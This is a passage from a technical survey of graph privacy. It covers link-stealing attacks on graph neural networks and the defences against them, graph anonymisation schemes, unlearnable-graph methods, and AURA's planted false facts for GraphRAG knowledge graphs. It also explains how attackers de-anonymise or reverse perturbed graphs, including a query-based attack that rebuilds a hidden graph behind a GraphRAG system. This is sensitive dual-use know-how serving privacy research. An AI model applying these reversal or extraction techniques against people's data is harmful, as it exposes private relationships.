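NARGIS never gave the best protection for a GCN. On Cora, an attacker who could also train on Citeseer had an AUC of 0.93 against an undefended GCN and 0.88 against either tuned version of NARGIS. LapGraph with $\varepsilon=0.1$ reduced the AUC to 0.51.

It also did little against LinkTeller, which measures how much a change in one node's features alters another node's output. On Citeseer with GraphSAGE, the attack's AUC fell only from 0.99 to 0.97, while EdgeRand reduced it to about 0.50. Mostafiz and colleagues explain that their defence loss was designed to make linked nodes' outputs less similar and does not include this influence.

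The two-layer averaging model shows why learned features are a poor defence against LinkTeller. The attack subtracts one model output from another, and a fake node's features contribute the same amount to both, so they cancel out. The extra edge does have a small effect. Joining G to B, one of the two most central people, lowers B's influence on C from 0.263 to 0.257. In a real GNN the features do not cancel out completely, because the layers are not linear.

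Another weakness is that NARGIS trains its surrogate only once, before the defence has altered the outputs, whereas PPGSL keeps training new surrogates as the graph changes. Mostafiz and colleagues argue that retraining the surrogate would offset every adjustment, so the defence could never succeed. They exclude adaptive attackers from their threat model, although a real attacker could adapt.

Some of the tested attackers knew part of the true graph, so they trained on the defended outputs and did much better. On Citeseer with GraphSAGE, the version tuned for privacy held the simplest attack to an AUC of 0.66, but an attacker who knew some of the edges and the nodes' attributes still reached 0.84. LapGraph did only slightly better against that attacker, holding it to 0.82. None of the tests covered an attacker who knew about the fake nodes and designed an attack around them.

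### Recognising fake nodes

An owner who uses NARGIS keeps the fake nodes hidden and returns predictions only for the real ones. If the owner publishes the graph instead, an attacker who can recognise all the fake nodes can delete them and recover the original graph exactly.

Chester and colleagues considered an attacker who removes one group of equal-degree nodes at a time, runs the anonymisation algorithm on the rest, and checks whether the result matches the released graph. They argue that this check is hard because nobody knows an efficient way to decide whether two arbitrary graphs have the same structure. This is weak protection, since existing software can compare most real graphs quickly. Their stronger argument is that fake nodes sometimes share a degree with real people, so removing the whole group would remove real people too.

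An attacker may not need to rerun the algorithm if the fake nodes look unusual. In *Adversarial Camouflage for Node Injection Attack on Graphs*, Tao, Cao and colleagues (2022) tested how easily standard software can find injected nodes. The nodes came from attacks meant to make a GNN misclassify products in a graph of Amazon purchases. Five anomaly detectors, which look for nodes that differ from the rest, found an average of 98% of the nodes injected by one leading method. When the method also had to make each fake node resemble its neighbours, the detectors still found 91%. Deleting the flagged nodes reduced the GNN's error rate from about 99% to about 20%, so the injection had lost its effect.

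Tao and colleagues concluded that a fake node has to match the real ones in its whole neighbourhood, in features and in structure. They trained their injection method against a second model, which was trained to tell fake neighbourhoods from real ones. On the same graph, this raised the GNN's average error rate under seven detection and defence methods from 26% to 51%, so many of the camouflaged nodes must have survived. *JANUS* (2025) applies a similar standard, training a model to generate each new node together with its edges so that the changed graph resembles the original statistically and structurally.

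The need for camouflage limits what a defender can do with a fake node. The features that best confuse a link-stealing attacker may be features no real node would have. In Cora, every feature of a real paper is 0 or 1, but NARGIS can give a fake paper's features any value. Anyone who saw the graph could immediately pick out the ten fake papers.

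## Changing whole subgraphs

Two people with the same degree can have very different neighbourhoods. When the owner of the six-person graph joins a fake node G to E, E has four neighbours, as many as B and C. But only one pair of E's neighbours (B and C) is connected, compared with three pairs of B's neighbours and three of C's. An attacker who knows how E's neighbours are connected can therefore pick out E from the three nodes of degree 4.

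Subgraph perturbation changes a node's surroundings as one unit. Some methods give each node's surroundings the same structure as those of other nodes. Others replace links at random, but only with links to nodes in the same part of the graph.

### Matching neighbourhoods

*Preserving Privacy in Social Networks Against Neighborhood Attacks* (Zhou and Pei, 2008) defines a node's neighbourhood as its neighbours and the edges among them. Its condition, neighbourhood anonymity, requires every node's neighbourhood to have the same structure as those of at least $k-1$ other nodes. The owner meets this condition by adding edges and making labels vaguer, for example by changing "dentist" to "medical doctor". The owner keeps all the real edges and adds no fake nodes.

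Finding the fewest edges to add is NP-hard, so Zhou and Pei use a greedy algorithm:

1. The owner splits each neighbourhood into connected pieces and gives each piece a code. Two pieces get the same code only if they have the same structure, which makes neighbourhoods quick to compare.
2. The owner takes the unprocessed node with the largest neighbourhood and finds the $k-1$ others that would be cheapest to match to it.
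3. The owner pairs up similar pieces and adds the missing edges. If a piece has too few nodes, the owner brings in an outsider, preferably an unprocessed one with few links.
4. If a new edge changes a node that the owner has already processed, the owner makes the same change for the rest of its group and puts the whole group back in the queue.

The algorithm always finishes, in the worst case with a complete graph and no informative labels.

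In a graph of 57,448 physics authors and 120,640 co-author links, 1.3% of authors failed the condition for $k=5$ and 12.0% failed it for $k=20$. When the graph also showed each author's institution, these shares rose to 12.7% and 23.2%. Adding fewer than 6% more edges fixed this, even at $k=20$.

The protection covers only one step around each person. Suppose the owner joins G to both E and F. A, D, F and G then each have two neighbours who know each other, so their neighbourhoods match. But an attacker who knows that both of A's friends have four friends can rule out F and G, leaving only A and D. *Preserving Privacy with Probabilistic Indistinguishability in Weighted Social Networks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2016) studies an attacker who has this kind of knowledge and also knows the edge weights. Zhou and Pei left wider neighbourhoods to future work because their size grows exponentially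 with each step.

Making neighbourhoods match also fails to protect a private attribute that all the matching people share. If all $k$ candidates have the same disease, the attacker learns the target's disease without knowing which candidate is the target. Zhou and Pei (2010), in *The k-anonymity and l-diversity approaches for privacy preservation in social networks*, add l-diversity, which requires a variety of sensitive values among the candidates.

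### Giving every node a structural double

*K-Automorphism* (Zou, Chen and Özsu, 2009) aims to protect against an attacker who may know any amount of structure. An automorphism is a rearrangement of a graph's nodes that leaves the pattern of edges unchanged. Swapping B and C in the original six-person graph is one example, but no automorphism of that graph moves E or F. In a k-automorphic graph, every node has at least $k-1$ doubles that an attacker cannot tell apart from it by structure alone. Formally, the graph must have $k-1$ automorphisms that send each node to $k-1$ different nodes other than itself.

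The owner of the original graph can achieve this for $k=2$ by joining one fake node, G, to A and another, H, to D:

| Nodes | Neighbours of each |
|---|---|
| B, C | Each other, A, D and E |
| A, D, E | B, C and one node of degree 1 |
| F, G, H | One of A, D and E |

If B and C swap places, A moves to D, D to E and E to A, and F, G and H move with their neighbours, every node moves but the graph's edges stay the same. An attacker who knows only structure has at most a 50% chance of finding B or C and a one-in-three chance of finding A, D, E or F. Knowing that two of the three degree-1 nodes are fake doesn't help, because deleting any two produces a graph with the original's structure, and the attacker cannot tell whether the remaining one is F.

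Zou and colleagues' algorithm, KM, usually adds false edges between real people instead. It has three steps, shown here for $k=2$:

1. **Partition.** The owner divides the graph into blocks and pairs up their nodes. Here the blocks could be ABE and DCF, with A paired with D, B with C, and E with F.
2. **Alignment.** The owner adds edges until the blocks match. ABE contains the edges AB and BE, but DCF contains only CD, so the owner adds CF.
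3. **Edge copying.** For each edge between blocks, the owner adds an edge between the partners of its two ends. The edge CE therefore needs a copy, BF. The other edges between blocks already have theirs.

This takes two false edges, the same number as adding fake nodes. It gives each person one double, whereas the fake nodes gave some people two, but the owner does not have to invent anyone.

In general, each real edge needs at most $k-1$ copies, so KM adds at most $(k-1)|E|$ edges. At $k=10$, that could mean nine false edges for every real one. Zou and colleagues argue that real networks are symmetrical enough to make this unlikely. To exploit that symmetry, KM looks for the largest pattern that occurs at least $k$ times and uses its occurrences as blocks. It then expands the blocks one step at a time as long as this lowers the estimated number of new edges.

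They tested KM with $k=10$ against methods that match only degrees or neighbourhoods. On a network of 129 nodes, an attacker who knew a pattern of more than 12 edges around a target could find fewer than ten matches in the graphs those other methods produced. KM's graphs always had at least ten matches. KM generally preserved utility better than neighbourhood anonymity but worse than degree anonymity.

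Releasing the graph more than once can undo this protection if nodes keep their ID numbers. In an example from Zou and colleagues, the candidates for Bob are nodes 4 and 7 in one release and nodes 2 and 7 in the next, so Bob must be node 7. They fix this by giving some nodes several IDs, so that node 2 becomes "2 or 4" in the second release. This makes it harder to follow individuals over time. After 10% of the links in a co-author network had changed, the average node needed eight IDs.

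### Why symmetry does not hide links

The two fake nodes leave B and C as the only nodes of degree 4, so their friendship is as exposed as it was in the original graph. KM's version has the same problem, because B and C are its only nodes of degree 5.

*K-Isomorphism* (Cheng, Fu and Liu, 2010) describes the extreme case of a group in which everyone is linked to everyone else. All members look the same in the graph, but an attacker who knows that someone is in the group also knows that they are linked to every other member. The attacker doesn't need to work out which node is that person, because every candidate leads to the same conclusion.

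Their solution is to publish $k$ separate parts with identical structure and no edges between them. Suppose the attacker has found one possible position for Alice and one for Bob in each part, and the two positions are linked. Alice and Bob are linked only if they are in the same part, and the probability of this is

$$k \times \frac{1}{k} \times \frac{1}{k} = \frac{1}{k}$$

Cheng and colleagues also proved that this is the only way a graph with at most $k$ connected parts can give the guarantee. If the graph had a single largest part, an attacker who worked out that both people were in it would know that a path connects them.

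For $k=2$, the owner of the six-person graph could publish the triangles ABD and CEF by deleting AC, BC, BE and CD and adding AD and CF. Everyone now looks the same, so an attacker who knows only the structure gives B and C a 2-in-5 chance of being in the same triangle. But this removes half of the real edges, and two of the six published edges are false.

In a large graph, the owner looks for small connected patterns that occur at least $k$ times without sharing nodes, and puts one copy in each of the $k$ parts. If a pattern has too few copies, the owner extends similar patterns to match it. Every possible edge in one part then has a counterpart in each of the others, and the owner must include either the whole set of $k$ edges or none of it. The algorithm includes the sets with the fewest missing edges first, and stops when it has added about as many edges as it deletes, counting those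 lost between parts. Without this balance, deleting edges would often require the fewest changes in a sparse graph.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method with $k=10$ on samples from a co-author network, an email network and LiveJournal. The total number of edges changed by 76 in the co-author graph, which had 11,786 edges, and by 1,511, or about 11%, in one email graph. These are net changes, so they do not show how many real edges the owner replaced with false ones. In most cases, the distributions of degrees, path lengths and clustering stayed close to the originals.

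Splitting the graph into ten equal parts, however, leaves about 90% of all pairs of people with no path between them, so nobody can use the graph to study how a rumour or disease might spread through the whole population. Cheng and colleagues suggest treating each part as a large sample instead.

The $1/k$ figure also depends on Alice's part being independent of Bob's. But the algorithm moves connected groups together, so friends are probably more likely than strangers to end up in the same part. An attacker who knows Alice and Bob belong to the same circle could reasonably put the chance of a link above $1/k$.

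### Redrawing links within parts of the graph

An owner can hide links without making the graph symmetrical by replacing some of them at random. Randomising over all pairs of nodes tends to connect nodes that are far apart, which distorts path lengths and communities. *Limiting Link Disclosure in Social Network Analysis through Subgraph-Wise Perturbation* (Milani Fard, Wang and Yu, 2012) reduces this distortion by giving each link a direction, changing only its destination, and choosing the new destination from the same part of the graph.

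The owner first divides the nodes into groups with few links between them. Each group and all the links that lead to it form a part. The owner keeps each link's destination with probability $p$, and otherwise replaces it with one drawn at random from the $m$ destinations in the same part. The draw may pick the original again, so the link stays unchanged with probability $p + (1-p)/m$ and moves to any particular other destination with probability $(1-p)/m$.

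If the first of these probabilities is $\gamma$ times the second, then, since all the probabilities add up to 1,

$$P(\text{unchanged}) = \frac{\gamma}{m-1+\gamma}$$

The privacy requirement sets $\gamma$. Suppose an attacker initially gives a possible destination a probability of at most $\rho_1$. After seeing the published link, they should give it at most $\rho_2$. By Bayes' rule, the published link can multiply the odds by at most $\gamma$, so the largest safe value satisfies

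$$\frac{\rho_2}{1-\rho_2} = \gamma \, \frac{\rho_1}{1-\rho_1}$$

With $\rho_1 = 1\%$ and $\rho_2 = 40\%$, this gives $\gamma = 66$. A link then stays unchanged about 5.5% of the time if there are 1,132 possible destinations, but 37% of the time if there are 113.

A smaller set therefore preserves more of the graph and keeps any false links closer to the real ones, but it also leaves the attacker fewer possibilities. Someone who knows the set can already guess the destination correctly with an average probability of $1/m$. Setting $P(\text{unchanged})$ equal to $\rho_2$ and solving for $m$ gives $m = 1/\rho_1$, or 100 destinations in this example. With fewer than 100, more than 40% of the published links are real, so an attacker who assumes they are all real will exceed the intended limit.

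Milani Fard and colleagues measure the initial risk by popularity, the share of sources that link to a given destination. Dividing the graph raises this share. In a network of 1,132 people, someone with eight incoming links has a popularity of 0.7%, but if all eight fall in a part with 320 sources, the popularity rises to 2.5%. That exceeds the 1% limit, so the guarantee no longer covers links to this person. To reduce the problem, an optional balancing step moves some links between parts.

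The next table shows the results for a university email network. "Still protected" means the share of people below the 1% limit in the whole graph who stayed below it in every part. (Only 73% of people were below it to begin with.)

| Parts | Average destinations per part, before balancing | Unchanged links / still protected, without balancing | Unchanged links / still protected, with balancing |
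|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,132 | 5% / 100% | 5% / 100% |
| 10 | 113 | 37% / 41.5% | 23% / 99.8% |
| 50 | 23 | 75% / 12.0% | 67% / 56.8% |
| 100 | 11 | 85% / 4.9% | 83% / 41.7% |

Splitting the graph into ten parts, with balancing, looks like the best compromise. It keeps more than four times as many links as randomising over the whole graph and still protects nearly everyone. Balancing raised the average number of destinations to 291 per part, well above the minimum of 100.

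The best utility results come from much smaller parts. With 100 parts and no balancing, the changed email network was closer to the original on almost every measure than a network randomised over the whole graph. Milani Fard and colleagues argue that the owner can skip balancing in this case by merging the parts into one published graph, which leaves each person's overall popularity unchanged. But about 85% of the links in that graph are real, so an attacker who assumed every link was real would be right more than twice as often as the 40% limit allows.

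### Choosing replacements around each person

Milani Fard and Wang's *Neighborhood Randomization for Link Privacy in Social Network Analysis* gives each person a separate set of decoys without dividing the graph. The decoys are chosen where possible from nodes within a few steps, whereas other methods find a replacement by taking a short random walk. The set excludes the person and their real contacts, and no decoy can replace two of the same person's links. Every replacement is therefore a new, false link, and the expected share of published links that are real is exactly $p$.

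In this method, the size of the set does not change that share. Suppose someone has $d$ links and $s$ decoys. The owner replaces $d(1-p)$ links on average, so each decoy appears with probability $d(1-p)/s$. Doubling the set halves each decoy's chance of appearing, so the expected number of decoys that appear stays the same. A larger set offers a wider choice of false destinations, but it may have to include more distant nodes, which distorts the graph more.

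A's friends in the six-person graph are B and C, so A's decoys are D and E, both two steps away. B has four friends and only one possible decoy, F, which isn't enough if the owner replaces more than one of B's links. The method therefore requires everyone to be linked to less than half of the network, which is rarely a problem in large social networks.

Milani Fard and Wang tested the method on the email network and a larger co-author network with $p=0.5$. They varied the maximum distance to the decoys from two to five steps and the number of decoys from two to four times the person's number of links. Distance had a large effect on utility, but the number of decoys had little. Compared with randomising over the whole graph, the method reduced the error in path lengths and the largest eigenvalue by about 35% on average. Rankings of people by measures such as centrality were about 10% closer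 to the originals.

Whole-graph randomisation does worse partly because most people have few incoming links. A destination chosen at random from the whole graph is therefore likely to be unpopular, so popular people lose links and unpopular people gain them. Choosing nearby destinations reduces this effect and may also make false links harder to spot, since two people with a mutual friend could plausibly be friends.

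The method preserved the graph better than subgraph-wise perturbation with 10 parts on the email network and 100 on the co-author network. It did slightly worse with 50 and 500 parts respectively, but at those settings few people were still protected without balancing.

Changing only the destinations of links leaves each person's number of outgoing links intact, so an attacker can still use that number to find people. Milani Fard and Wang suggest applying degree anonymity first.

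The method has another weakness when links run both ways, as they all do in both test networks, because it randomises each direction separately. With $p=0.5$, both directions of a real link survive 25% of the time. If everyone has twice as many decoys as links, two people who are decoys for each other appear linked in both directions only 1/16 of the time, and there are at most two such pairs for every real link. An attacker who looks only at two-way links can therefore expect at least two-thirds of them to be real, instead of the intended half. The owner can prevent this by giving each two-way link a single direction before randomising it.

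## Changing a graph so that stolen copies are useless

Some owners worry less about what a graph reveals than about who profits from it. A thief with a copy could train a model on it or use it to answer questions. Before any theft, the owner can change the graph so that it looks normal but gives bad results to anyone who uses it without permission.

### Making the data too easy to learn

A model learns by adjusting its weights to reduce its loss, a measure of its errors on the training data. *Unlearnable Examples* (2021) introduced error-minimising noise, small changes to images that make the loss low from the start. The model then has almost nothing to correct and learns little about the real content.

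In a collection of molecules, half of them toxic, the owner could add a triangle of atoms to every toxic molecule and a square to every harmless one. A model trained on this collection can separate the two classes by the added shapes alone, which is the easiest way to reduce its loss. An ordinary molecule has neither shape, so the model can only guess. The thief may not notice, because any stolen molecules set aside for testing contain the same shapes.

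Ideally, the owner would find the changes that cause the most errors on clean data after the thief has trained a model. Checking each possible change would mean training a new model every time, so defenders solve an easier problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \underset{i}{\text{average}} \Bigl[ \min_{\delta_i} L\bigl(f_\theta(G_i \oplus \delta_i),\, y_i\bigr) \Bigr]$$

Here $G_i$ is a graph, $y_i$ its correct label, $\delta_i$ the owner's changes to it, and $f_\theta$ a surrogate model with weights $\theta$. The owner alternates between training the surrogate and changing the graphs, and both steps reduce the same loss $L$.

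### Flipping edges

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Graph*, applied this idea to edges. A pixel can become slightly darker, but an edge is either there or not, so the owner uses gradients to decide which pairs of nodes to flip:

1. The owner calculates how the surrogate's loss would respond to a small increase in each entry of the adjacency matrix, whether or not the pair has an edge.
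2. If the gradient is positive, deleting an existing edge should lower the loss. If it is negative, adding a missing edge should.
3. The owner flips the pairs with the largest gradients, and stops when the budget runs out or no remaining flip would lower the loss.

PPGSL also uses a surrogate to choose edges, but to hide links.

The best-known result comes from COLLAB, a set of 5,000 collaboration networks in three classes. Liu and colleagues report that changing at most 5% of the potential edges reduced a model's accuracy from 77.33% to 42.47%.

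A potential edge is any pair of nodes, linked or not, so flipping 5% of them can change a sparse graph greatly. If $n$ nodes have an average degree of $d$, flipping 5% of all pairs means $0.05(n-1)/d$ flips for every real edge. About half of all pairs in a typical COLLAB network are linked, so this means one flip per ten real edges. In the sparser citation graph Cora, it would mean about 34 flips per real edge, so false links would far outnumber real ones.

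Liu and colleagues therefore also limit the flips to a share of the existing edges. They give no value for this second limit in *Unlearnable Graph*, but a longer paper by several of the same researchers does. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *GRAPHCLOAK*, set the budget for a graph with $V$ nodes and $E$ edges at

$$c = \bigl\lfloor \min\bigl(E/10,\; 0.05\,V^2\bigr) \bigr\rfloor$$

An undirected graph has fewer than $V^2/2$ edges if each one counts once, so $E/10$ is always below the 5% limit. The owner may therefore flip one pair for every ten real edges. A typical network in IMDB-BINARY, a set of graphs about film actors, has 97 edges, which allows nine flips. The six-person graph, with eight edges, would allow none.

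### GraphCloak's three methods

GraphCloak offers edge flips and two alternatives. One changes the nodes' features, using the same kind of gradients as the edge flips. The other needs no surrogate, because the owner generates one small random pattern for each class, usually with five nodes, and puts it into every graph of that class in place of five randomly chosen nodes. The table shows a GCN's accuracy on clean graphs after training on changed ones.

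| Dataset | No change | Random flips | Chosen flips | Changed features | Planted pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLLAB | 84.7% | 79.2% | 77.5% | 66.9% | 61.6% |
| IMDB-BINARY | 78.3% | 73.0% | 69.7% | 68.5% | 61.8% |
| PROTEINS | 71.5% | 68.8% | 66.7% | 68.9% | 41.0% |
| MUTAG | 83.3% | 84.2% | 80.7% | 83.3% | 36.0% |

These results cast doubt on the earlier figure for COLLAB. Chosen flips did less than two points more damage than random ones. Across four types of GNN, the largest drop in accuracy from chosen flips on COLLAB was from 77.8% to 63.0%, and random flips brought the same model down to 65.7%. The earlier experiment may have used a larger budget. Either way, edge flips within GraphCloak's limits are weak protection. They are also slow to choose, taking about 64 hours on COLLAB, compared with 25 minutes for planting patterns.

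Planting works better, but it can replace much of a small graph. A molecule in MUTAG has 18 atoms on average, so replacing five nodes changes more than a quarter of it. A COLLAB network has about 74 nodes, so the same replacement changes only 7% of it.

Liu and colleagues ran seven anomaly detectors on the IMDB-BINARY graphs, and most gave the changed graphs scores similar to or lower than those of the originals. However, the detectors scored how unusual each node was. They did not search for a pattern that recurs in every graph of a class, which a thief who suspected a planted pattern could do.

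Thieves can also weaken the protection by mixing in clean data. If some graphs lack the false shortcut, training on them pushes the model to learn the real differences between classes, and its accuracy rises sharply. Planted patterns resisted this best. With 80% of the IMDB-BINARY graphs changed, accuracy was still only 63.2%.

A very small budget may help the thief. On the protein dataset ENZYMES, one model was about one point more accurate when trained on graphs with chosen flips than when trained on the originals. The difference is well within the variation between runs, but Liu and colleagues suspect that small changes can add useful variety to the training data. They advise owners to stay above a minimum budget but have no method for finding it.

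Another countermeasure is adversarial training, in which the thief trains on versions of the data altered to make the model fail. For images, *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) reports that this can completely cancel error-minimising noise, and proposes a stronger kind of noise. On the graph dataset MUTAG with planted patterns, adversarial training raised the accuracy of one type of GNN from 36.0% to 65.8% but slightly lowered that of a GCN.

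Honest users may want the same data for a different purpose, so Liu and colleagues also tested whether protecting one label makes another harder to predict. They planted patterns in Tox21, a set of molecules with results from several toxicity tests. A GCN's accuracy fell from 76.0% to 37.0% on the protected label and from 62.3% to 53.0% on another. They had roughly balanced the two values of each label, so guessing would be right about half the time. The second drop, which they describe as slight, therefore removed about three-quarters of the model's advantage over guessing.

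### Protecting several tasks at once

Liu, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *MUGEN*, identify three problems with these earlier methods. First, both protect only against models that classify whole graphs, although a thief might want to classify nodes or predict links. Second, minimising the loss alone produces changes that do not differ clearly between classes, so the false shortcut is often weak. Third, GraphCloak changes categorical features, such as the type of an atom, by random sampling, and on MUTAG 49.4% of the sampled updates increased the loss they were supposed to reduce.

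MUGEN changes only the nodes' features and keeps every node and edge, so it is not a structural perturbation. The owner trains one surrogate with a separate output for each task, and looks for feature changes that work for all the tasks together. To strengthen the shortcut, the owner also minimises

$$\underset{c \ne c'}{\text{average}} \; \frac{s_c + s_{c'}}{\lVert \mu_c - \mu_{c'} \rVert}$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average of the numbers that represent class $c$, and $s_c$ is how far its members typically lie from that average. If two classes each have a spread of 1, moving their centres from 2 to 10 apart reduces this ratio from 1 to 0.2. Tight, distant clusters are easy for a model to learn.

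For categorical features, the owner uses gradients to shortlist changes, calculates the actual loss for each one, and keeps a change only if it lowers the loss. The owner can change other features by at most 0.2 standard deviations.

The next table shows how much performance on clean data fell across four types of GNN when the owner and the thief used the same type. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Task and measure | Dataset | Drop in score |
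|---|---|---|
| Classifying graphs (F1) | ENZYMES | 0.29 to 0.51 |
| | MUTAG | 0.22 to 0.34 |
| | PROTEINS | 0.15 to 0.28 |
| Classifying nodes (F1) | PubMed | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| | PROTEINS | 0.03 to 0.20 |
| | Cora | 0.06 to 0.08 |
| | ENZYMES | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Predicting links (AUC) | Cora | 0.06 to 0.14 |
| | PubMed | 0.01 to 0.02 |

MUGEN protects more than one task, but very unevenly. A thief could use the altered data to predict links in PubMed or classify nodes in ENZYMES almost as well as with the original data.

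Liu and colleagues also compared feature changes with GraphCloak's edge flips, using all 16 combinations of the owner's and the thief's GNN types. On ENZYMES, feature changes reduced accuracy by 32 points on average, and edge flips reduced it by 8. On MUTAG the averages were 21 and 11, but all the MUTAG differences are multiples of five points, which suggests that the test set had only about 20 molecules.

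Keeping the edges intact also gives the thief the complete, accurate structure, so MUGEN hides no links and does not prevent anyone from calculating degrees or finding communities. The tests covered thieves who randomly hid some features or dropped some edges during training, but not a thief who discarded the features and trained on the structure alone.

### Planting false facts in a knowledge graph

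GraphCloak and MUGEN spoil the released data for everyone, so an owner who wants honest users to train on it has to give them the original. A company that uses its own graph every day needs a change it can undo instantly.

*Making Theft Useless* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method, AURA, for knowledge graphs that supply facts to language models. A GraphRAG (graph retrieval-augmented generation) system looks up facts related to a question and passes them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. A drug company might run one on its private data about compounds, genes and diseases. A watermark doesn't help if someone steals the graph and uses it privately, because the owner never sees the thief's answers. Encrypting the whole graph would slow every query.

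AURA adds false facts, through both edge insertion and node injection, in four steps.

**Choosing where to add them.** The owner looks for a minimum vertex cover, the smallest set of nodes that includes at least one end of every edge. In the six-person graph, B, C and E form one, so false facts around those three people would sit next to all eight friendships. Finding the smallest set is a hard problem. An exact solver took almost an hour on 150,000 nodes and failed on 180,000, so the owner uses a greedy method for larger graphs. It picks the node with the highest value of

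$$\sum_{v \in N(u)} \frac{d_u}{d_v}$$

removes that node and its edges, and repeats until no edges remain. The score favours well-connected nodes whose neighbours have few other links. On a graph of 1.76 million nodes, this produced a cover of 19,924.

The owner uses a link-prediction model to generate candidate false edges. Given "*Titanic*, directed by", the model ranks possible directors, and the owner takes the top names, such as Martin Scorsese, leaving out the true one. Some of these "false" edges may be true, since people normally use link-prediction models to find facts that a graph is missing. For candidate fake nodes, the owner uses a language model. It might generate a film called *Sinking of the Lusitania*, which then receives a copy of every fact about *Titanic*, including its director, James Cameron.

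To find the most harmful false fact for each chosen node, the owner asks a GraphRAG system a set of questions with and without each candidate false fact, and measures how much the meaning of the answers changes. Each node gets the candidate that causes the largest change. Choosing candidates at random instead made the false facts 10–15% less harmful.

Every node and edge, real or fake, gets an extra property with an ordinary name such as "remark". This property contains an encrypted 0 for real or 1 for fake, which only someone with the owner's secret key can read.

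### What the thief gets

Wang and colleagues tested AURA on four sets of questions with four language models. A system using the stolen copy gave wrong answers to about 95% of the questions that a system using the original graph answered correctly. The results hardly changed when the thief's software used different methods to look up facts.

"Wrong" here includes correct answers with something false added. For MetaQA, a set of questions about films, 56.6% of the wrong answers still contained the true fact. Another 24.7% were entirely wrong, and in the remaining 18.7% the model declined to answer. About 59% of all answers contained the truth, with or without a false addition. A thief who needs one reliable answer would find these answers useless, but one who wants a shortlist of compounds to test in a laboratory might still benefit.

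AURA also adds many false facts. The owner added 252,145 to MetaQA's 134,741 real ones, so almost two-thirds of the stolen graph is false. The total is high because each fake node comes with a full set of copied facts.

Even so, standard detectors found few of the false facts. One that looks for unusual structure caught 4.1%, one that checks whether connected entities belong together caught 3.3%, and together they caught 5.5%. A stronger method scored the plausibility of every fact with a model trained on the original graph, which a real thief would not have. It removed 19.8% of the false facts and raised the thief's accuracy from 5.3% to 17.7%.

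None of these tests involved a thief who knew how AURA works. A fake node copies the facts of one real node, and these all link to other real nodes. The real node keeps its facts and may gain some false ones. Such a thief could search for pairs where one node has all the facts of the other, and suspect the node with fewer. Two real films rarely have the same director, writer, cast and year, so well-described films would be the easiest to check.

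The thief could also ask a language model to judge each fact before using it. In the tests, models instructed to rely only on the facts they received sometimes still picked the true fact from their own knowledge. Wang and colleagues expect this to happen less with private data, which is not in a language model's training data.

### How the key works

The simplest key is a list of changes. If the owner of the six-person graph deletes BC and adds AF, anyone who knows those two pairs can reverse both changes and recover the original. *Learnability Lock* (Peng and Chen, 2022) applies the same principle to images, using a reversible transformation that prevents models from learning. Someone with the key can reverse it and train normally.

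AURA stores the list of false facts inside the graph as encrypted tags, so the key stays short however many the owner adds. When an authorised user asks a question, the system retrieves all the related facts and decrypts their tags. It first discards everything that comes from a fake node, then any remaining false edges, and passes the rest to the language model.

In the tests, authorised users got the same facts and answers as with the original graph. Decrypting a tag took about a hundredth of a millisecond, and total response times rose by 1% to 14%, mostly because the system had to retrieve a larger set of facts. This exact match depends on the system retrieving every related fact. If it retrieved only the ten most relevant, false facts could displace true ones before the filter ran.

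The encryption must also be randomised, so that the same flag produces a different string each time. Otherwise the graph would contain only two tags, and a thief could separate real facts from false ones without decrypting anything. Wang and colleagues assume randomised encryption in their proof that the tags reveal nothing without the key. The proof does not cover clues in the facts themselves.

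Wang and colleagues assume that the key stays secret. If it leaks, the thief can decrypt every tag, delete the false facts and recover the original graph exactly. The live system needs the key for every query, so someone who breaks in to copy the database may also find the key unless the owner stores it separately.

Changing the key does not protect copies already stolen. It protects later copies only if the owner also replaces the false facts, since anyone with the old key knows which ones they were. But a thief with both an old and a new copy could then remove the false facts without either key, by keeping only the facts that appear in both copies.

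An insider doesn't need the key, because the system gives authorised users clean answers. By asking enough questions, they could gradually rebuild the graph. Wang and colleagues consider this unlikely, since only staff can use the system and a large number of queries would look suspicious. However, *Query-Efficient Agentic Graph Extraction Attacks on GraphRAG Systems*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, presents an attack designed to rebuild a hidden graph with a limited number of queries, choosing each question based on earlier answers. Limiting the number of queries may therefore give less protection than Wang and colleagues assume.

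## How attackers reverse the changes

A reversal attack identifies the owner's changes to a graph and removes them to recover the original. Careless changes break the patterns found in real graphs, which helps the attacker find them. For example, friends usually have friends in common, but two people picked at random in a large network usually have none, so an edge added between them can stand out. Fake-node detectors also rely on broken patterns.

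The six-person graph shows the problem after the owner adds the edges FA and FD, which give A, D, E and F three friends each. An attacker who sees only the released graph can count the common neighbours of each linked pair:

| Edges | Common neighbours |
|---|---|
| BC | 3 |
| AB, AC, BD, CD, BE, CE | 1 |
| EF, FA, FD | 0 |

An attacker who flags every edge whose ends share no neighbour will find both false edges and one real edge, EF. Deleting all three leaves a graph that differs from the original in one pair of nodes instead of two. The attacker cannot do better using structure alone, because A, D and E now have the same neighbours (B, C and F). Even an attacker who knows that F originally had only one neighbour would have a one-in-three chance of guessing which node it was.

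### Separating structure from noise

Wu, Ying and Wu (2010), in *Reconstruction from Randomized Graph via Low Rank Approximation*, look for patterns across the whole graph instead of around each edge. They use the eigenvectors of the released adjacency matrix, each of which gives every node a number. Adding up all the eigenvectors, weighted by their eigenvalues, reproduces the matrix exactly. The attacker keeps only the $r$ terms with the largest eigenvalues, ignoring their signs:

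$$\tilde{A}_r = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \tilde{\lambda}_i\, \tilde{x}_i \tilde{x}_i^{T}$$

The leading eigenvectors describe large-scale structure, such as communities. Random changes are spread thinly over all the eigenvectors, so keeping only the leading ones removes a lot of noise and relatively little structure. The entries of $\tilde{A}_r$ are no longer all 0 or 1, so the attacker treats them as scores. If the original graph had $m$ edges, the attacker links the $m$ pairs of nodes with the highest scores.

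In the six-person graph with FA and FD added, the leading eigenvalue is 3.39. Its eigenvector gives B and C 0.48 each, A, D and E 0.38 each, and F 0.34. With $r=1$, the scores are:

| Pairs | Score |
|---|---|
| BC | 0.77 |
| B or C with A, D or E | 0.61 |
| BF, CF | 0.54 |
| AD, AE, DE | 0.49 |
| EF, FA, FD | 0.43 |

The top seven pairs are all real friendships. An attacker who knows there were eight friendships has to choose BF or CF as the eighth, and neither is real.

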